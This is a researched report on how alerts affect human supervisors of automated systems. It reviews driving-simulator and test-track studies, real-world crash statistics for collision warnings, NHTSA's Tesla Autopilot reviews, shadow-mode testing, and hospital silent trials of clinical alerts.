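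The students also caught about 95 percent of the failures that the aid missed. But they had expected misses from the start, and the gauge failed once a minute on average, so checking it was nearly always worthwhile. A driver who checks the road for a threat that appears once in 1,000 hours almost never finds one.

Suppressing alerts has the same effect on the supervisor as using a detector that misses threats. If supervisors know that the system withholds some alerts, and dangers are common, they can compensate by watching more closely. The experiment provides little evidence about supervisors who don't know that alerts are withheld and have seen no emergency for months.

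*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), an experiment with student pilots, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The pilots performed a tracking task similar to flying while a display warned them of conflicts with other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with alerts less but performed better on the tracking task. The paper concluded that misses were harmful and that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved performance. This fits Meyer's theory better, since the pilots could apparently leave more of the monitoring to an alarm that rarely missed a conflict.

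The two results do not necessarily conflict. Dixon and colleagues compared extreme cases, in which every error was a false alarm or every error was a miss. A designer normally chooses a point between them, and accepting some extra false alarms may be worthwhile to reduce misses, even if accepting very many is not.

### The 70 percent estimate

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, combined the results of 20 studies to find out how reliable an aid must be to improve people's performance. The average benefit disappeared at a reliability of about 70 percent, and below that people did worse with the aid than without it.

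This figure describes how people behave. It can't be a mathematical limit, because a person who ignored a bad aid completely would do as well as someone without one. But people rely on an aid more than they should, especially when they are busy, or are interrupted by its alarms. Training or a less intrusive alarm could therefore change the figure.

The estimate is also too simple to serve as a design rule. Both of Dixon and colleagues' faulty aids were 60 percent reliable, but only the one with false alarms made people significantly worse at detecting failures than people with no aid. People whose aid missed failures also did slightly worse, but that difference could be due to chance. Each group had only about eight people, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

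A bigger problem is that "reliability" counts every moment when the system correctly gives no alert. By that measure, the lenient detector in the earlier example was 99.99 percent reliable, although almost all of its alerts were false. The laboratory studies could use a single percentage because threats were common in them. When threats are rare, a designer who aims for 70 percent reliability still knows almost nothing about whether drivers will tolerate the alerts.

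### Early and late warnings to distracted drivers

Researchers can use driving simulators to test, without endangering anyone, whether a warning prevents collisions. Lee, McGehee, Brown and Reyes (2002) placed drivers behind a car that braked suddenly, and distracted some of them. Compared with no warning, an early warning reduced collisions by about 81 percent and a late one by 50 percent. Warnings also helped drivers who were not distracted.

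According to the time condition, an early warning should work better than a late one, but the late warning still halved the number of collisions. This is evidence against withholding an alert just because it would come later than the designer would like, as long as there is still some time to respond.

In real traffic, earlier warnings bring more needless alerts, and drivers may respond to them in different ways. Lees and Lee tested their distinction between random and unnecessary alarms with 64 drivers aged 20 to 35, who drove for about 27 minutes on a simulated urban road with a 35 mph speed limit. One group had a system that warned only of the five events that required action. A second group also received 12 unnecessary alarms, for example when a parking car adjusted its position without entering their path. A third received 12 random alarms that matched nothing on the road, and the last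 group had no system. Half the drivers in each group searched through a list of phrases on a touchscreen while driving.

Drivers braked for 82 percent of the unnecessary alarms and 35 percent of the random ones. Trust doesn't explain all of this gap, because something was happening on the road when the unnecessary alarms sounded. Drivers' later responses to real danger, when every system gave the same warning, are more telling. Drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group, including those whose system had always been right. Drivers who had received random alarms slowed down less and had to steer around the hazard more often.

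The drivers' trust ratings are consistent with this. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.8 for the system with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 for the accurate system and 2.5 for the one with random alarms. In both systems with extra alarms, only 5 of 17 alarms, or 29 percent, were for events that required action. The loss of trust therefore depends on whether the driver can see what caused the alerts, as well as on the share of alerts that are true.

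When a danger developed over a few seconds, distracted drivers with any of the three systems, even the one that gave random alarms, took their foot off the accelerator sooner than those with no system. Among drivers who were not distracted, those with the accurate system or the random alarms reacted more slowly than those with no system, perhaps because they had begun to wait for the alarm. A warning is therefore most useful to people who are least able to notice the danger themselves, as Horvitz and colleagues' calculation implies.

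After the Key Largo crash, Tesla argued that warnings about objects outside the lane would teach drivers to ignore the system. This experiment weakens that argument, because a driver can see a parked car and understand why it set off an alarm. But the experiment involved 12 unnecessary alarms in 27 minutes. A system that responded to every parked car on a city street could easily give that many in one minute, and at that rate understanding the cause would do little to stop drivers from ignoring the alarms.

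The results call for caution for two further reasons. Drivers with unnecessary alarms braked more for harmless events, slowing by an average of 3.35 metres per second, which could cause a rear-end collision in dense traffic. Lees and Lee also recorded too few crashes, spread too evenly across the groups, to show that any system prevented one. When a car pulled out suddenly at the end of the drive, none of the systems made a measurable difference.

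### Announced and silent failures of automation

Responding to a warning is harder for a person supervising an automated car than for an ordinary driver, because the supervisor may first have to find the wheel and pedals and work out what the car is doing.

Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of how long people take to resume control. People took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer if they were holding a phone or another device. They also took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request or no request.

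In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) call a failure silent if the car gives no explicit alert. In the earlier work they reviewed, drivers took roughly one to two seconds to respond to silent failures when the need to steer was obvious. Some needed considerably longer to bring the car back under steady control. A failure signalled only by a warning light can also be silent in effect if the driver is looking elsewhere.

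In their own experiment, participants sat in a simulator while an automated car drove round a bend. A few seconds into each 15-second trial, the car began to steer slightly wrong. The researchers measured how severe a failure was by how long the car would take to leave the road if nobody intervened. In one setting this was 4.7 seconds, so a driver who took over after 1.7 seconds had 3 seconds to spare. In some trials, participants also had to count certain letters they heard.

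Drivers took longer to respond to milder failures, which is reasonable because these are harder to see and leave more time. Failure severity and the counting task affected when and how drivers corrected the car. From these results, the researchers predicted that a large share of realistic failures would end badly.

They argue that averages hide much of the danger. Suppose drivers take 2 seconds on average to respond to a silent failure, with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, and the car leaves the road after 3 seconds. The average driver responds with a second to spare, but if response times follow a bell curve, about one in ten drivers responds too late. An alert that did nothing for the average driver could still be worthwhile if it sped up the slowest ones.

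Direct comparisons of announced and silent failures are less conclusive. In *Under pressure*, a simulator study of technical faults and cyberattacks, drivers resumed control six times after a silent failure and nine times after an announced one. A difference that small could be due to chance. The announcement did seem to hold drivers' attention, because fewer of them went back to their word search (24, compared with 32 after the silent failure). But the silent failure affected the turn signals and the announced one was a ransomware attack, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the announcement and how much from the more alarming fault.

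Drivers can sometimes anticipate a failure without an alert. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise situations that their automated car could not handle. When they could predict a failure, they watched the road differently, put their hands on the wheel earlier and took over sooner than when they could not. Such training works only if the driver can see the situation coming. The Ford drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia had no sign, on the road or the dashboard, that their cruise control ignored stationary cars at high speed.

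### Drivers who crashed while looking at the hazard

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) found that supervisors do not always avoid a hazard they are looking at, although the usual case for an alert is that they may be looking elsewhere. In the study, 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving each supervised an apparently self-driving car on a test track. For half an hour the car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h and drove almost perfectly. Then the vehicle in front swerved and revealed an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead.

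The first 30 drivers received short instructions to supervise the car and were told that it was designed to drive itself throughout the trip. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself for this group, and only one driver steered before it did. The instructions encouraged inattention, so these results show what can happen when a company oversells its system, but they are weaker evidence about drivers who understand its limits.

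The other 76 drivers received much better instructions, and reminders if they looked away for too long. This time the car neither braked nor warned them about the obstacle.

| Preparation | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | 16 | 5 |
| Classroom training | 30 | 7 |
| Classroom training, with hands on the wheel required | 30 | 9 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the obstacle. The reminders worked as intended, and none of the 16 drivers with the manual looked away for more than eight seconds. But five of them still crashed, and all five were looking ahead for the last five seconds. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not help either.

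Halfway through the drive, the car had drifted into the next lane with the 16 drivers who had read the manual, and six of them let it drift. Although this had shown them that the car could make mistakes, almost a third of the group still hit the bag fifteen minutes later.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the videos of the 76 drivers to find the stage at which their responses failed. The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, before the vehicle in front hid it again. Drivers who later said they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle showed surprise about as early as those who had not, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching it. But the trusting drivers began to steer later, 1.1 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for the others. All 21 crashes involved trusting drivers, and about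 half of those who crashed never steered.

In interviews, almost all the drivers who crashed explained that they had expected the car to act. One had been about to steer round the bag but held back because he thought the car would do it. These drivers had seen the obstacle but did not know that they had to avoid it themselves.

The trust ratings need some care because the researchers collected them after the event. A person who has just driven into an inflatable car has good reason to say they trusted the automation. But the late steering is visible in the videos, so that evidence does not depend on anyone's memory.

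These results change one conclusion from the theory of alerts. Horvitz and colleagues calculated that an alert adds little for a driver who has already seen the danger, but that applies to a driver in full control of the car. A supervisor also has to know whether the automation will respond, and cannot learn this by looking at the road. A car that has detected an obstacle and decided not to brake for it has this information.

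The driver would also have had time to respond to an alert. At 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, a car braking at 9 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop. If an alert had sounded when the obstacle reappeared 60 metres ahead, the driver would have had two seconds to start braking. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that an earlier prompt would have led to an earlier response, but they did not test one. The alert's content would probably matter. A general reminder to look ahead would not have helped people who were already looking, but "brake now" or "car will not stop" might have corrected their mistake.

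More recent work suggests that the delay also occurs outside Volvo's test track. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared the two in a simulator. When a hazard developed, drivers supervising a hands-off system made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, than drivers in manual control. Most of the manual drivers acted before they were forced to.

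### Displaying what the car has detected

A car could prevent some of these misunderstandings by continuously displaying what it has detected or how confident it is. The supervisor could then notice that a pedestrian is missing from the display, or that the system's confidence is low, before any alert is due.

Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested 59 drivers in a simulator. As snow made automated driving harder, one group saw a display of how well the car could cope. These drivers took control faster when they needed to, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. This is sensible if the display is accurate. But if the car overestimates how well it can cope, as Uber's did when it planned to pass Elaine Herzberg on the right, a supervisor who depends on the display will be worse off than one who watches the road.

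Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction*, gave the supervisor a narrower task. Their system was designed for pedestrians near a road without traffic lights, where software has difficulty predicting who will cross. It sorted them into three groups:

- If the software was confident that a pedestrian would cross, the car slowed and did not ask the human.
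- If it was confident that the pedestrian would not cross, the car drove on.
- If it was unsure, it treated the pedestrian as a risk, prepared to slow down and asked the human whether the risk was real.

The human could only cancel a needless precaution, so the car still slowed down if they were distracted and did nothing. By contrast, Uber's action suppression relied on the operator to intervene, so an inattentive operator left the pedestrian unprotected.

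In a simulator experiment with 18 participants, this interface led to more accurate interventions and smoother driving than a conventional system in which the human took over the controls. Participants also found it easier to use. But showing people what the car had recognised could divide their attention and make their interventions worse. Putting the detections and the controls together on one touchscreen reduced this problem by letting people respond where they were already looking.

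The design causes needless slowing, which increases with the number of uncertain detections. It also requires enough time for a person to study a screen and touch it, which may be realistic when a pedestrian is far ahead but not when only two seconds are left.

Alerts with more levels have had mixed results. Sorkin and colleagues' early experiments favoured likelihood alarms, but the student pilots who watched for traffic conflicts did no better with three levels of alert than with two. Researchers are still studying how much information a takeover request should convey. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, treat the request as a cue that prepares the driver for a particular task, which could be more useful than a tone that means only "take over".

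### How the laboratory changes people's behaviour

Threats are far more common in most of these experiments than in real life. In Dixon and colleagues' study, the gauge failed about once a minute. Mole and colleagues introduced a steering error into every trial, although some errors were negligible. People who expect a failure every few seconds watch for it, so they probably respond faster than a driver who has seen none for a year. Such experiments therefore probably underestimate how much a supervisor needs an alert.

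These experiments may also exaggerate the annoyance of false alarms. Lees and Lee cite a road trial in which drivers received one warning per 100 miles, and a little under half of the warnings were false. The drivers in their own experiment covered about 16 miles and heard up to 17 alarms, a rate of more than 100 per 100 miles. A real driver has days to forget one false alarm before the next. But real drivers also go much longer without a true alarm that would restore their trust, and a half-hour experiment cannot show which effect is stronger.

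Another difficulty is that the danger was simulated. Some of the Volvo employees who hit the rubbish bag said that the test was controlled and that a collision would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed in the group with the manual had deliberately decided not to intervene. They would presumably have been less willing to wait if a child had been in the road. But drivers were probably more careful than usual in other ways, because two researchers sat behind them and cameras recorded their faces. Nobody knows whether these influences cancel out, so the 28 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often such crashes would happen in traffic.

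Comparisons within an experiment are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers, because every group shares the same artificial conditions. We can reasonably conclude that inexplicable alarms damage trust more than understandable ones, and that drivers can watch a hazard without realising that they have to act. A half-hour session with a researcher in the back seat cannot show how many crashes a warning prevents, or how many drivers will eventually switch it off in their own cars.

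## Collision warnings on the road: crash rates, false activations and drivers who switch them off

Researchers have used police crash records to estimate how many collisions warnings prevent. For some years, carmakers sold some cars with forward collision warning alone and others with automatic emergency braking as well, so researchers could compare both groups with cars that had neither. Warnings alone prevented some crashes, but warnings combined with braking prevented far more.

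### Crash reductions with and without automatic braking

*Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) used police reports from 22 US states from 2010 to 2014. Jessica Cicchino works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers. She mostly compared cars whose buyers had paid for an optional system with cars of the same model whose buyers had not. She also studied two Volvo models that braked by themselves at up to 19 mph without warning the driver first.

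A larger study later came from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the safety regulator NHTSA pool their data. In *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues linked equipment records for 47 million vehicles to police reports from 13 states. The table gives the reduction in crashes where the car ran into the back of another vehicle.

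| System | Cicchino, all crashes | Cicchino, injury crashes | Aukema and colleagues, all crashes | Aukema and colleagues, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 27% | 20% | 16% | 19% |
| Low-speed braking, no warning | 43% | 45% | – | – |
| Warning and braking | 50% | 56% | 49% | 53% |

Aukema and colleagues estimated that a warning alone reduced crashes with serious or fatal injuries by 21 percent. The margin of error runs from a 7 percent increase to a 41 percent reduction, so we don't know whether the warnings prevented these crashes.

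PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), which covers 98 million vehicles, again puts the reduction for warning and braking together at 49 percent. The reduction rose from 46 percent for 2015–2017 models to 52 percent for 2021–2023 models. For the same combination, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) reports a 55 percent reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries.

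Neither study has a figure for warnings alone, because very few new cars now have a warning without braking. According to PARTS's *Market Penetration Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2024), the share of cars with a collision warning rose from 13 percent for 2015 models to 94 percent for 2023 models, while carmakers merged the warning into automatic braking. The best estimates for a warning alone therefore come from cars that are now at least six years old. USDOT's *Study Estimated 22 Percent Reduction in Large Truck Crashes* (2025) summarises research on video from commercial fleets, in which heavy lorries with a collision warning had an estimated 22 percent fewer crashes.

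The effect of a warning is harder to measure in cars that can also brake by themselves. Every car with automatic braking in the PARTS data also had a warning, so nobody can separate the two effects. Cicchino studied Volvos that braked without a warning, but they did so only at low speed, and she had to compare them with other makes. The seven-point gap between their 43 percent and the 50 percent for the combined systems is therefore a poor measure of what the warning contributed.

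### How researchers compare the cars

A simple count of crashes would mislead, because some cars spend more time in traffic than others. The PARTS researchers had no reliable mileage for each car, so they used a method called quasi-induced exposure. They counted how often cars of each kind ran into another vehicle from behind, and how often another vehicle ran into them. The second number serves as a measure of exposure, on the assumption that a collision warning does not affect it. Then

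reduction = 1 − (striking / struck, with the system) / (striking / struck, without it).

In the January 2025 study, cars with automatic braking were the striking vehicle in 115,248 crashes and the struck vehicle in 364,432, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without it, the numbers were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. The first ratio is 58 percent lower than the second.

PARTS then adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the speed limit, the weather and the car's model year, which lowered the figure by nine percentage points to the published 49 percent. Newer cars are more likely to have automatic braking, but they also crash less for other reasons, so a simple comparison can overstate the system's benefit. The adjusted figure may still reflect other differences between drivers.

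On the other hand, the estimates are too low if many drivers had switched their systems off, because the researchers knew only whether a car had left the factory with one. The estimates also depend on which cars and how much data are included. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) first put the benefit of automatic braking at about 40 percent. The figure rose to 50 percent after the researchers added one more carmaker and another year of data from some states.

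### Why the estimates for warnings differ

Cicchino's 27 percent and the later 16 percent may be closer than they look. She counted crashes per insured vehicle per year, so she could check separately how often other vehicles ran into the cars she studied. Cars with only a warning had 13 percent fewer of these crashes, while cars with warning and braking had 20 percent more.

If the systems caused these changes, being struck is not a neutral measure of exposure. A 16 percent reduction in the ratio would then mean that striking crashes fell to 0.84 × 0.87 = 0.73 of their former number, a reduction of 27 percent, which matches Cicchino's figure. With warning and braking together, striking crashes would have fallen to 0.51 × 1.20 = 0.61 of their former number, a reduction of 39 percent rather than 49. Braking's advantage over a warning alone would shrink from 33 percentage points to 12.

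One plausible explanation is that drivers who get a warning brake earlier and more gently, which gives the vehicle behind more time, whereas automatic braking is sudden. But the owners of cars with warnings may instead have driven less in heavy traffic. In that case the ratio correctly removes the difference, and 16 percent is the better estimate. The Volvos somewhat support the second explanation, because they also had 12 percent fewer rear impacts even though they braked abruptly without warning. The exact match with Cicchino's figure may be a coincidence.

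Uber and Ford both feared that sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind, and the 20 percent increase is the most direct evidence that it might. The braking may have been necessary, since a car that stops for a real obstacle can also be hit from behind. The balance still favours automatic braking. If a group of cars would otherwise have had 100 crashes of each kind, they would have 50 fewer as the striking vehicle and 20 more as the struck one.

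### Where the systems help less

Lane departure warnings tell a driver that the car is drifting out of its lane but leave the steering to them. In the January 2025 study, cars with only this warning left the road in single-vehicle crashes 2 percent less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Cars that also steered themselves back into the lane had about 5 percent fewer of these crashes, a statistically significant difference.

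Aukema and colleagues suggest that the lane systems may do so little because drivers turn them off, perhaps half the time. That can't be the whole explanation, because if a warning reduced crashes by 2 percent across all cars while half the drivers had it switched off, it prevented only about 4 percent of crashes for the rest. A drowsy or drunk driver may not respond well to any alert, and many drivers whose cars drift have too little time to react.

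The benefit for pedestrians is also small. Cars with pedestrian braking, which always came with a pedestrian warning, had 9 percent fewer frontal crashes with people on foot, on bicycles or using devices such as scooters. The margin of error puts the reduction between 3 and 14 percent. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash seems optimistic compared with this figure, though the crash records also include people who stepped out from behind parked cars.

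Ordinary automatic braking also works less well for some drivers and on some roads. Aukema and colleagues found that warning and braking together reduced rear-end crashes by 50 percent on straight roads but only 34 percent on curves, and by 34 percent for drivers aged 75 and over. They found no such variation for warnings alone, but far fewer cars had only warnings, so a difference would have been harder to detect. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) did not measure effectiveness directly, but it shows a similar pattern. Cars with automatic braking account for an unexpectedly large share of rear-end crashes among older drivers, on curves and on wintry roads.

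Better detection also reduces crashes. In *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2017-2021*, Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues found that automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 49 percent in cars that used radar, with or without a camera, and by 40 percent in cars that used only a camera.

### How often warnings sound in normal driving

Crash records don't include false alarms that passed without incident. To count those, researchers have to lend ordinary drivers cars fitted with recording equipment. At the rates in the road trial that Lees and Lee cite, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would get about 120 collision warnings. Of these, 50 to 60 would be false, or roughly one a week. At an average of 30 mph, that is about one false alarm every seven hours of driving, which is between the rates for the lenient and strict detectors in the earlier example.

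Two large US trials measured how drivers responded to such systems over several weeks. In the Automotive Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) trial, 96 people drove cars with a collision warning and adaptive cruise control. They liked the cruise control but had mixed opinions of the warning. Their acceptance of the warning was not significantly related to how many alerts they received. This fits Lees and Lee's finding that drivers tolerate extra alarms if they can understand them.

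In the Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) trial, 108 drivers each borrowed a car for six weeks. Once the warnings were active, drivers left their lanes less often and used their turn signals more. They also followed other vehicles slightly more closely, possibly because they relied on the system to warn them and felt safe with a smaller gap. Lane warnings have only a weak effect on crashes, so most of the lane departures they prevented were probably harmless.

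### Which warnings drivers switch off

IIHS researchers inspected 983 cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service, so they didn't have to rely on drivers' memories. The collision warning or automatic braking was on in 93 percent of the cars that had it, but the lane system was on in only 51 percent. Consistent with the first figure, Aukema and colleagues assume that most drivers leave collision warning and braking on.

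Nuisance alerts probably explain the difference. A driver who cuts a corner or moves over for a cyclist knows that the car is crossing a line, and the lane warning sounds anyway. Collision warnings are rarer and concern something most people would want to hear about. But an inspection can't establish why a warning was on or off. Some owners may never have opened the settings menu, and some cars switch the collision warning back on every time they start.

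These figures weaken the argument that drivers will disable a collision warning that is sometimes wrong, but they come from cars designed to suppress many detections. Drivers accept the warnings that remain, though as Tesla's lawyers pointed out after Key Largo, they might not accept a tone for every parked car outside the lane.

### The Tesla recall of October 2021

On 23 October 2021, Tesla began sending a software update to drivers who were testing its "Full Self-Driving" beta. Some of them soon reported collision warnings and sudden braking when there was no danger. Tesla told NHTSA in its recall report that communication between two of the car's chips could fail after the car came out of standby, and that the software then misjudged the speed of other vehicles.

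Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it, and switched off collision warning and automatic emergency braking on the affected cars. It restored both functions with corrected software a few days later. The recall covered 11,704 vehicles, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the fault.

Switching off automatic braking was reasonable, because a car that stops for no reason on a motorway is dangerous. That danger also largely justified withholding the warning in this case, since the warning depended on the same faulty speeds, but it did not justify withholding the warning in Tempe or Key Largo.

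Tesla's drivers still lost a safeguard that many had probably come to rely on. An on-screen notice, like the one suggested for Ford's 65 mph limit, could prompt drivers in that position to leave a larger gap.

### NHTSA's reviews of Autopilot crashes

In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles while Autopilot was on. Its June 2022 review covered 16 crashes with emergency and road maintenance vehicles. In most of them, the collision warning sounded immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking activated in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the first impact.

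In crashes where investigators had video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

With the braking force assumed for Tempe, a driver at 60 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a warning about three seconds before impact to stop in time. A warning in the last second can at best reduce the speed of the collision, so simply saying that these cars warned their drivers is misleading. The scene had been visible for more than twice as long as a driver needed, but NHTSA's summary does not show when Tesla's software first detected a threat. We therefore cannot tell whether the software detected the vehicles late or detected them early and suppressed the warning.

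NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after examining 956 reported crashes. In 109 of them, it had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. This was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was at least ten seconds. Most of the 109 drivers had time to respond to an early warning, though many would not have needed one if they had been watching the road.

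NHTSA could not work out how often cars crash while using Autopilot, partly because Tesla did not know. Tesla's cars mostly sent data about crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive restraint, and NHTSA estimated that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. A car also needs a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna to send anything. Even a complete record of crashes would have left out every driver who heard the warning, looked up and braked in time. The reviews are therefore good evidence that warnings often came too late, but not of how often they worked.

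### Finding the false activations in fleet data

Manufacturers could fill this gap by recording every activation, including those that led to nothing. They would then have to decide which ones were false, which is hard. If a car brakes for a pedestrian who then steps back, nobody can observe what would have happened if the car had not braked.

*Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) distinguishes three tests that engineers use to judge whether an intervention was necessary: whether the driver would have expected it, whether the situation was objectively dangerous, and whether a collision would otherwise have happened. Braking for a pedestrian who then steps back may pass the first two tests and fail the third. Two companies using different tests could therefore report very different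 false-alarm rates for the same system.

Engineers often ask people to label the recordings, but labellers disagree and may not know which object triggered the brakes. If the software brakes for an object that does not exist while a real cyclist is nearby, a labeller may wrongly approve the decision.

Betschinske and Peters replace this judgement with a rule. They compare the collision the software predicted with what the other road user actually did. Because the driver may have braked, they calculate where the car would have been had it followed its recorded path without that braking. If the car and the other road user would have collided, they count the prediction as true.

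They tested the rule by simulating a deliberately simple braking system on drone recordings of real traffic. The system could brake only after a predicted collision had persisted for more than 0.3 seconds. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 6 metres in 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 metres during Uber's one-second wait.

| Type of road | Distance driven by cars | Brake activations | Average distance per activation |
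|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 35,961 km | 0 | – |
| Motorway exits | 20,776 km | 14 | 1,484 km |
| Roundabouts | 1,101 km | 66 | 17 km |
| Intersections | 602 km | 169 | 3.6 km |

These numbers include true and false activations, and a commercial system would perform much better. But the same software and thresholds produced about 400 times as many activations per kilometre at intersections as at motorway exits. A single false-alarm rate for a car therefore means little unless we know where people drove it. A designer might reasonably use different alert thresholds on different kinds of road.

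The rule also needs a recording that continues after the activation. The researchers had to set aside 108 of 358 events because one of the road users left the drone's view before the predicted collision. If a car stored data only up to the moment it braked, researchers could not apply the rule to any of its activations.

Crash files can't replace such recordings. In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues used camera images that Volvo cars had stored before 33 collisions with pedestrians. Such images can help engineers find out why a system missed someone, but they don't show how often it braked or sounded an alert for a pedestrian who was in no danger.

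Betschinske and Peters designed their rule to be conservative, so that when it is wrong, it should label a justified activation as false. It errs this way partly because it treats the car's recorded path as the one the driver intended. If the driver swerved to avoid a real collision, the paths never crossed, so the rule counts the activation as false. This bias is sensible when a manufacturer has to prove that its car rarely brakes unnecessarily, but it would be wrong for deciding whether to suppress a warning, because the false alarms would include cases where the driver avoided a collision only by swerving.

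## The same detection shown to some and hidden from others: shadow mode and hospital trials

Developers can find out how often a new alert would be wrong before anyone sees or hears it, by running the detector on live data and only logging its output. Carmakers call this shadow mode, and hospitals call it silent mode. Some hospitals have also shown the output for some patients while hiding it for others.

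### How shadow mode works

Engineers first connect the detector to the data it would use in service. The detector stores each finding with the time and the readings it was based on, and the engineers later compare this log with what happened.

Suppose a detector runs silently on hospital wards for six months and flags 1,000 patients, of whom 200 become seriously worse within 12 hours. Another 50 patients become seriously worse without a flag. The detector caught 200 of 250 emergencies, or 80 percent. Twenty percent of its alerts would have been right, so p in the threshold formula is 0.2.

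Tesla described its shadow mode in a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International. Features run in the background "without actuating vehicle controls", and the company compares them with its existing driver assistance and with what drivers do. Tesla said hundreds of thousands of customers' cars tested features this way during normal driving. According to Teslarati, the cars log the moments when Autopilot would have acted.

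Comparing software with drivers works well as long as the drivers are right. If the software would have braked, the driver did not, and nothing happened, the detection was probably false. But the disagreement was a sign of danger in Key Largo, where the driver kept his foot on the accelerator while a shadow feature identified the parked Tahoe as a hazard.

Hospitals can test a detector silently by hiding its output from doctors and comparing it with each patient's later diagnosis. *The silent trial* describes a model for finding blockages that make infants' kidneys swell. In development it had an AUC of 0.90, meaning that it ranked a random infant with a blockage above a random infant without one 90 percent of the time. When it ran silently on live patients, the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The researchers traced the problem to differences in the infants' ages and in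 which kidney was affected, and to a change in image format. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests. If the hospital had shown the first version's output to doctors, they would have received worthless advice.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a longer test. A children's hospital stored predictions of how long patients would stay for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024, then compared them with the actual stays. Practice varies a good deal between hospitals. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites 2026 work that found no formal guidance on running such tests.

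Silent tests can make a correct prediction look false, as *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* illustrates with emergency triage. If staff recognise a very sick patient unaided and treat them in time, the patient does well, and the detector seems to have been wrong. Betschinske and Peters had to correct for drivers' braking for the same reason. Even a perfect log can't show what staff would have done if they had received an alert.

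### Kidney-injury alerts: no benefit overall, and more deaths at two hospitals

Acute kidney injury is a sudden decline in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It has no symptoms of its own, and doctors often miss it. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested an alert on 6,030 adults at six hospitals in the north-eastern United States.

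When someone opened a patient's electronic record, the software checked for a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. If it found kidney injury, it randomly assigned the patient to one of two groups. For 3,059 patients, a pop-up appeared whenever a doctor or anyone else who could order treatment opened the record. Anyone who agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis stopped seeing the pop-up for that patient for 48 hours. For the other 2,971 patients, the software logged "silent" alerts that staff could not see.

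Within 14 days, 21.3 percent of the alert group and 20.9 percent of the silent group had died, started dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury. The relative risk was 1.02, where 1 means no difference, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.13. The alerts are therefore unlikely to have reduced the risk by more than about 7 percent.

Staff did notice the alerts. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4 percent of patients in the alert group, compared with 34.8 percent in the silent group, and recorded the diagnosis for 70 percent, compared with 63 percent. But they consulted kidney specialists equally often in both groups.

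At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group died (15.6 percent), compared with 33 of 386 in the silent group (8.6 percent). The relative risk of death was 1.82 (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72), and fell to 1.58 after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. They reviewed every death and checked whether fluids, drugs or an overload of other alerts could explain the gap, but found no cause.

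Chance may explain part of this difference, because the researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. However, the silent group's death rate matched the rate at these two hospitals two years earlier, so that group had not been unusually lucky. The published numbers imply that the alert group had about 27 more deaths than expected at the two smaller hospitals and about 27 fewer at the four teaching hospitals. The apparent benefit could easily be due to chance, but a reader who takes the harm as proven has reason to consider that the alert also saved lives at the teaching hospitals.

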